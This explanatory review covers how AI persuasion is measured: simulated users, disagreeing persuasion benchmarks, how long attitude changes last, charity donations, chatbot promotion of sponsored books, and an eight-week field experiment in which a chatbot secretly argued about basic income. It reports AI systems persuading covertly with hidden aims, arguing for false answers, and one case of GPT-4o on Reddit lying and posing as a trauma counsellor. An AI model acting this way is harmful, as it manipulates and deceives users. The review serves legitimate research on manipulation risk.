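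Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could accumulate in longer simulations, a problem they call simulation drift. Only the first rating comes from a person, and each simulated rating becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose a simulated user begins at 90 and each turn moves the rating a tenth of the way towards 50, whatever the persuader writes. After six turns, the rating is about 71. If the persuader was arguing against the statement, the 19-point drop would look like persuasion.

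The study didn't test this drift, because participants read one set of comments and had no conversation. The comments were also public, so the models may have seen them and people's reactions to them during training. If so, the simulations would probably be less accurate with new arguments.

How easily a simulated user changes its mind also depends on the model playing it. Chen and colleagues showed eight models online replies, half of which had changed the real poster's view. The published error rates imply that, when playing the poster, GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. Yet the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so the same result from simulated users run on different models is weak evidence that people would react that way.

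### Customers who don't leave

A simulated user may also be too willing to keep talking. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At up to three points in each conversation, a simulated customer read everything so far and wrote the next message. A language model labelled both this message and the real customer's message on a five-stage scale, from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

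Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Customers seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. On average, simulated messages overstated customers' interest by 0.40 of a stage for this group and by 0.09 of a stage for eventual buyers.

Part of the difference between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with an ideal simulator. Two customers may have written similar messages so far, although one has privately decided not to buy. A simulator given only their messages and profiles can't distinguish them, so it will overestimate one customer's willingness to buy and underestimate the other's. These errors should cancel out across all customers, but Chen's simulated customers were too willing to buy in both groups, so they were too willing overall.

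Chen also told the simulator that customers could be uninterested, curt or impatient. This cut the overall bias to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen concludes that better instructions can't solve the problem. One would also expect this result if the instructions had made the simulator roughly right on average, but it still had no information about what each customer had privately decided.

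Simulated users who rarely refuse can make pressure look effective. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers considered buying 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A company that trained its agent on the simulated reactions would reward the agent for pitching to people who were actually about to leave.

Some simulated users are harder to persuade than people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had to persuade a target without being told what the target knew or wanted. It failed with a bot that followed strictly rational rules, but succeeded with people more than half the time. So researchers can't assume that results from simulated users are always too high. The direction of the error can vary even with one kind of simulator. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which studied AI agents carrying out tasks for users, found that simulated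 users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated result wouldn't correct both errors.

### Nine tests and fifteen models

If automated tests measured one general ability to persuade, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests and ran them on fifteen language models. In seven of the tests, GPT-4.1 mini played the persuadee. The tasks included convincing the persuadee to eat less meat, getting it to accept a false answer and, in MakeMeSay, tricking it into saying a secret word. The other two tests scored written arguments without a persuadee.

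Seven different models came first on at least one test. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.25 among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated. Chance variation within each test was too small to explain the weak agreement.

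The little agreement there was came mostly from the smaller models, which usually ranked near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.00 among the five models that the researchers accessed through the developers' services, which included the most capable ones. This is a small sample, but these are the models that regulators worry about most.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The main analysis counts a refusal as an attempt with no effect, so a model that declines to manipulate gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, and it refused to play MakeMeSay at all.

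Refusals are harder to spot when a model doesn't state them. In the test where models had to argue for a false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the false answer in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for it, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all the models. If its corrections never misled the persuadee, its overall success rate would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that always complied and succeeded 63% of the time would look almost twice as persuasive, even though it argued less effectively.

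A single persuasion score combines how well a model persuades when it tries with how often it tries. A low score may be reassuring about the model as people can use it today, but much less so if someone could get around its refusals. Reporting refusals and indirect refusals separately from the success rate would let readers see whether a model scored low because it persuades poorly or because it often refuses.

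Refusals don't explain most of the disagreement, though, since a correlation of 0.34 is still weak. The kind of task seems to matter too. Rankings from the five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, compared with 0.03 for the three manipulation tests. Models that did well on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following also tended to rank higher on the rational tests, so some of the agreement among those tests may have little to do with persuasion.

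Even the persuadee's personality can change the ranking. In the test about eating less meat, GPT-4.1 mini played two characters, one easy to persuade and one hard. The models' rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.30, so the models that did best with one tended to do slightly worse with the other. Saying that one model is more persuasive than another therefore means little without specifying the task, the persuadee and how refusals were handled.

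### Where simulated users are enough

Simulated users are good for finding ideas and faults before an experiment begins. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) similarly concludes, in another field, that simulations can suggest concerns and failures but aren't accurate enough to estimate the size of an effect. The library could use them to test whether its assistant invents concert dates when someone objects, or whether the software drops a rating halfway through a conversation.

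Simulated users can also show whether a model is willing to manipulate. If the model agrees to play a con artist and starts asking for money, that is worth knowing even if no real person would have been fooled.

The Bayesian user could help test methods that label a user's attitude from text. Its belief is recorded at every turn, so a researcher could check whether the labels rise and fall with it. A method that fails this test is unlikely to do better with people, because the program was told to express its belief, while people have other reasons for what they write. For the same reason, passing the test would be weaker evidence that a method works with people.

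Researchers need real users to establish how far users' attitudes move, when they move, and who quits the conversation. They also need real users to show that training has made a system more persuasive, because a system trained on a simulator can learn tactics that work only on the simulator. Baidu used simulated customers to generate training data for a sales system, but judged the system by what real customers bought.

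Researchers can use simulated users to help choose which versions of an assistant to test with real people. Suppose the library has 20 versions of its assistant but can test only six with people. It could take the three that did best with simulated users and three chosen at random from the other 17, then randomly assign real users to the six. If the three chosen at random persuade people just as well, the simulated ranking was probably of little use.

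## What remains after the conversation and what happens in ordinary use

Suppose one of those six assistants does raise real users' ratings of the choir. The library still needs those users to feel the same way on Thursday, and preferably in three months' time. Researchers measure durability by surveying people again and working out the retained share:

retained share = effect at the later survey / effect immediately after the conversation

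Each effect is the difference between the persuaded group and the control group at the time of measurement. Suppose people who talk to the assistant rate the choir 40 beforehand and 52 afterwards, while a control group goes from 40 to 42. The immediate effect is 10 points. A month later the two groups are at 47 and 43, so 4 of the 10 points remain, a retained share of 40%. Ignoring the control group would give 58%, because the persuaded group kept 7 points of its 12-point gain.

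### How quickly the effect fades

In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked with GPT-4o gave their opinions again after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people who had discussed British policies with an AI or a human persuader rated the same issues again, a median of ten months after the conversation.

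*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a pilot study in which paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media are good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account.

Two smaller studies followed up with participants after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot argued with 53 people about how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an AI led people through a reflection meant to make them more open to being wrong.

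| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on political issues | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36–42% |
| AI on British policies | 10 months (median) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same policies | 10 months (median) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |
| Chatbot praising social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 58% |
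| Chatbot praising social media | 9 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD | 16% |
| Chatbot arguing for moral leniency | 2 weeks | 0.47 of a step | 0.47 of a step | About 100% |
| Reflection on intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 0.19 of a step | 0.19 of a step | About 100% |

SD stands for standard deviation, and the percentages come from unrounded figures where the papers give them.

Attitude changes seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 39% of the change remained after one month and people kept losing the same fraction every month, less than 0.01% would remain after ten. Instead, 14% remained, which suggests that a small part of the change is much more stable than the rest. However, the 39% and 14% figures come from different experiments with different models, so they aren't points on a single curve.

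The difference between 14% for AI and 5% for people is very uncertain. Given the margins of error at follow-up, AI's share could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, and the human share anywhere from zero to 26%. There was reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think, and attitudes formed with little thought tend not to last. The follow-up found no sign of this, but the intervals are too wide to rule it out.

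In absolute terms, AI stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. A lead can shrink this way even if both effects fade at the same rate. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a similar pattern for false beliefs. An AI dialogue corrected them better than a textbook at first, but its lead had shrunk two months later. Both groups still did better than a control group.

In the study of moral judgements, the chatbot's effect lasted two weeks but did not grow, although the study reports that it did. On the scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell by 0.50 points on a nine-point scale immediately after the conversation and were down 0.67 points at the follow-up. But ratings of the scenarios that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot also fell, by 0.03 and then 0.20 points. Subtracting these declines leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times.

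Even the 0.47 at follow-up may be too high. The chatbot argued for leniency only when someone's first rating was above 5, which makes regression to the mean likely. Those first ratings averaged 7.5, compared with 5.6 for the neutral scenarios, which would therefore show less regression. In the humility study, the margin of error for the retained share runs from about half to one and a half. Two weeks is also short enough for some people to remember their last answer and repeat it.

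### Who answers the second survey

Some people never answer the follow-up. This attrition can distort the retained share even if nobody changes their mind again. Suppose the assistant raises 50 users' ratings by 20 points and leaves another 50 where they were, an average gain of 10. A month later nobody's rating has changed, but only 40 of the persuaded users and 20 of the others reply. The average gain among those who reply is 13.3 points, so the effect appears to have grown by a third.

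Calculating both effects from the people who came back solves this problem, since the immediate gain among those 60 users was also 13.3. The ten-month follow-up used this method, which is why its immediate effects differ slightly from those in the original experiments. The method doesn't correct the bias that arises if people who have lost their enthusiasm are less willing to reply, because nobody knows what the missing people now think.

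Researchers can reduce the bias caused by dropout but not eliminate it. One method gives more weight to returning participants who resemble those who dropped out, and another estimates how far the result could shift if the missing answers were as unfavourable as possible. In the ten-month follow-up, people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human returned at the same rate, and AI's 1.5-point lead held under both methods. These checks support that lead more directly than they support the 1.9-point effect that remained among people who had talked with an AI.

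Six of the 53 people in the moral study didn't return. Their first ratings were almost the same as everyone else's (6.02 against 6.06 on average), but the chatbot may not have moved them as far as it moved the others.

A follow-up can also help distinguish real attitude change from politeness towards the researchers. Ten months later, many people will have forgotten which side their partner took, especially as many had discussed several policies. Politeness therefore can't easily explain the remaining 1.9 points. Carelessness wouldn't explain them either, because careless answers wouldn't favour the persuader's side.

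The other 11 points may not have been only politeness, because sincere changes can also fade as people forget arguments, hear opposing ones and talk to friends who disagree. The follow-up therefore gives a rough minimum for how much attitudes changed, but it doesn't show how much of the immediate effect was sincere.

### Donations

The final experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after a conversation. Some people talked about the charity, typically for ten minutes, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. A control group chatted about something neutral. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

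Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or 6.6 pence per person, and Claude raised them by 21.3 points. Claude raised more than the canvassers partly because it persuaded more people to give and partly because its donors gave larger amounts.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. People who had talked with Claude gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked with a canvasser, with a margin of error of 3.6 pence. Most of the original 14.7-pence lead had gone, though up to about a third of it could have remained.

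The fading matters less to the charity, because it keeps the money from the first decision even after the attitude weakens. A persuader who can ask for a donation, a signature or a purchase straight away does so while the attitude is strongest. The choir is in a weaker position because it needs Nora to decide again every Thursday.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people's willingness to give away a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The money was also a bonus they had just received, which is easier to give away than money they had planned to spend. Both objections apply more to the size of the effect than to AI's lead over the canvassers, because the canvassers were asking for the same money.

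### Choosing a book

People's purchases may be even easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Without promotion, people should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the researchers could measure persuasion without asking for an opinion first.

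Each person's detection score is the share of the books they suspected of being promoted that really were sponsored. People who suspected none scored zero. The table shows the average score.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
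| Chatbot that actively persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the chatbot's persuasive descriptions of the books added 34 percentage points over neutral ones. Hiding the aim weakened the persuasion, though the chatbot still did 18 points better than ordinary search.

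This is strong evidence about choices but weak evidence about attitudes, because few people can have had firm views on the books beforehand. The chatbot was mostly helping them form a preference. To see how much they valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues let them swap the book for $1. About two-thirds took the dollar, and the share who kept the book (30% to 39%) did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest, but the result would be the same if most people didn't much mind which book they got.

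After learning which books were sponsored, people could choose again, and most who had wanted their book still wanted it. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition, including the one with labels, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with ordinary search.

### Why actions and ratings diverge

Ratings can change by any amount, but joining a choir is a yes-or-no decision, so someone's rating can rise without them joining. Suppose one library user's rating rises from 20 to 40 after she talks to the assistant, but she still has no intention of singing. Another user, whose rating has been 80 for months, joins because the assistant finally sends the sign-up link. The two users' average rating has risen by 10 points and the choir has one new member, although the new member's own rating didn't change.

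The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that different kinds of message work best for raising support and for getting signatures. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue raised support for a petition the most and signatures the least (by 16.2 percentage points). Helping people make a concrete plan for acting raised signatures by 21.2 points, and a strategy that combined all the others raised them by 23.7. Versions of the persuader that people felt they had learned more from tended to raise support more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but how much people felt they had learned had no clear relationship with signing (−0.15).

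Advice can also change how people act on beliefs they already hold. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending. The AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but had little effect on their uncertainty or their understanding of economics. A survey of only their beliefs about inflation would have missed most of the effect.

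### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss the topic on which the AI was trying to persuade them. Nora, by contrast, had only asked about opening hours. In ordinary use, a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up or raise it unprompted, and users may not like being steered.

Velez and colleagues tested this in the field experiment that followed their pilot. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. After four weeks in which people got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

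| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly argued against the user's view on basic income | About autumn |
| One open conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Argued openly against the user's view on basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everybody, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it, and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view of the policy, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was neutral. Attitude changes in the control group were scored in the same way, so regression to the mean shouldn't have inflated the result.

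The researchers covertly instructed the model to wait for a natural opening, mention basic income at most once per conversation, and add one or two sentences of argument "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". If no suitable opening came up, the model was not to mention basic income. The researchers paid people in every group $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

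People answered one question about basic income in seven weekly surveys. In the final survey they answered three, before and after the conversation whose results are in the last column of the table. About 81% of each group took part in the final survey, so attrition is unlikely to have biased the comparison.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on the five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have moved about 1 vote in 100, with a margin of error that includes zero. The open conversation would have moved about 21 in 100.

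The weekly surveys show no gradual build-up. Differences between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, none of them distinguishable from zero. The final result is borderline, with a confidence interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069. It counts as significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which tests only for a shift in the expected direction.

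### Was it only that few people heard the arguments?

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end the share had risen to 60%. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, the whole of the average shift must have come from the people it reached:

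effect among people reached = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06

That is still only a sixth of 0.36. Low exposure would explain the entire gap only if the chatbot had reached fewer than one person in ten (0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09).

The calculation assumes that the covert group's instructions could change people's views only through conversations that mentioned basic income. If the instructions also slanted the chatbot's answers about taxes or welfare without naming the policy, some of the 0.034 would come from people counted as unreached, and 0.06 would be too high. Comparing 0.06 with 0.36 also assumes that people who bring up jobs and money are about as easy to persuade as everyone else.

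Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure that counted only people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The covert instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Under this definition, the effect is 0.068 (confidence interval 0 to 0.136). Even the top of that range is far below the effect of the open conversation.

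Part of the explanation is how long ago people had read the arguments. People in the open-conversation group gave their ratings as soon as they finished reading, while people in the covert group may have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among those who'd had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the average shift was 0.099, or 0.14 after correcting for exposure. Those people weren't a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the rapid early fading found in other studies.

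The tenfold difference therefore compares a fresh effect with a partly faded one. As a rough estimate, if the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 after a month, or to about 0.05 at the ten-month rate. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have measured the fading directly, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

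The covert arguments were also short. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion were proportional to word count, 54 words would produce an effect of about 0.09 (0.36 × 54 / 212), which is within the margin of error around 0.068. But the people who heard any arguments usually heard them in more than one conversation, so brevity explains the gap this well only if the later mentions added little.

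Velez and colleagues tested whether more exposure brought more persuasion by replaying each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the covert chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted chances went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because the overall effect was so small. Even if every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

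Subtlety probably weakened the arguments further. The covert chatbot often conceded the benefits of basic income before arguing against it, but argued in favour more directly. It moved opponents of the policy by 0.057 and supporters by 0.022. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22. Supporters were evidently persuadable, so the mild and less frequent arguments they received from the covert chatbot are a likely reason they hardly moved there.

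Concealment alone doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. The chatbot in the social media pilot also hid its aim, but the researchers had paid people to discuss the subject, and the immediate effect was 0.17. The concealed chatbot in the bookshop also persuaded users. In both cases, users had come to talk about what the chatbot was promoting.

### Laboratory strength and real-world reach

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users to have one. Subjects more divisive than basic income came up even less often on their service, with abortion accounting for 0.04% of conversations and immigration for 0.3%.

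They also found that people in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the service was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were around 0.12 standard deviations, several times the effect on attitudes. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but its persuasion would also be easier to detect.

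The experiment made persuasion easier than usual in some ways, because the researchers paid participants for regular use, chose a subject on which people's views are easy to change, and steered everyone towards economic topics in the last three weeks. It also made persuasion harder in others, because the instructions were deliberately mild, nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew from the start that they might see persuasive material. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot draws on, or keep trying to persuade users for years. Eight weeks is too short to show whether small shifts would eventually add up, although the weekly surveys showed no sign of this.

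Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the cost of generating the chatbot's text would suggest.

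In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is poor evidence about conversations because advertisements can't respond to the viewer. An election also has no control group, so the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements.

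Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more useful. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to its chatbot at all. Suppose that everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, as in the British experiments, and kept 39% of that until election day a month later. The average shift among all the voters it texted would be:

0.017 × 12.9 × 0.39 ≈ 0.09 points

A shift of less than a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale is too small to see in an election result. The lack of visible effects in the midterms therefore doesn't suggest that the large effects found in experiments are false.

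Some evidence of AI changing minds also comes from outside paid studies. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o write replies on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. Its accounts did better than about 98% of the human users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch still gives more weight to the small effects seen in the real world than to the experiments, but suspects that laboratory tests underestimate what the models could do without ethical limits.

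The people on that forum had already asked for an argument, much as the readers in the bookshop had asked for a book. Such requests are rare in politics so far. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But so many people use chatbots that 0.01% of conversations can still include a lot of voters. An open answer to a direct question is also closer to the conversation that produced 0.36 than to the passing remarks that produced 0.034.
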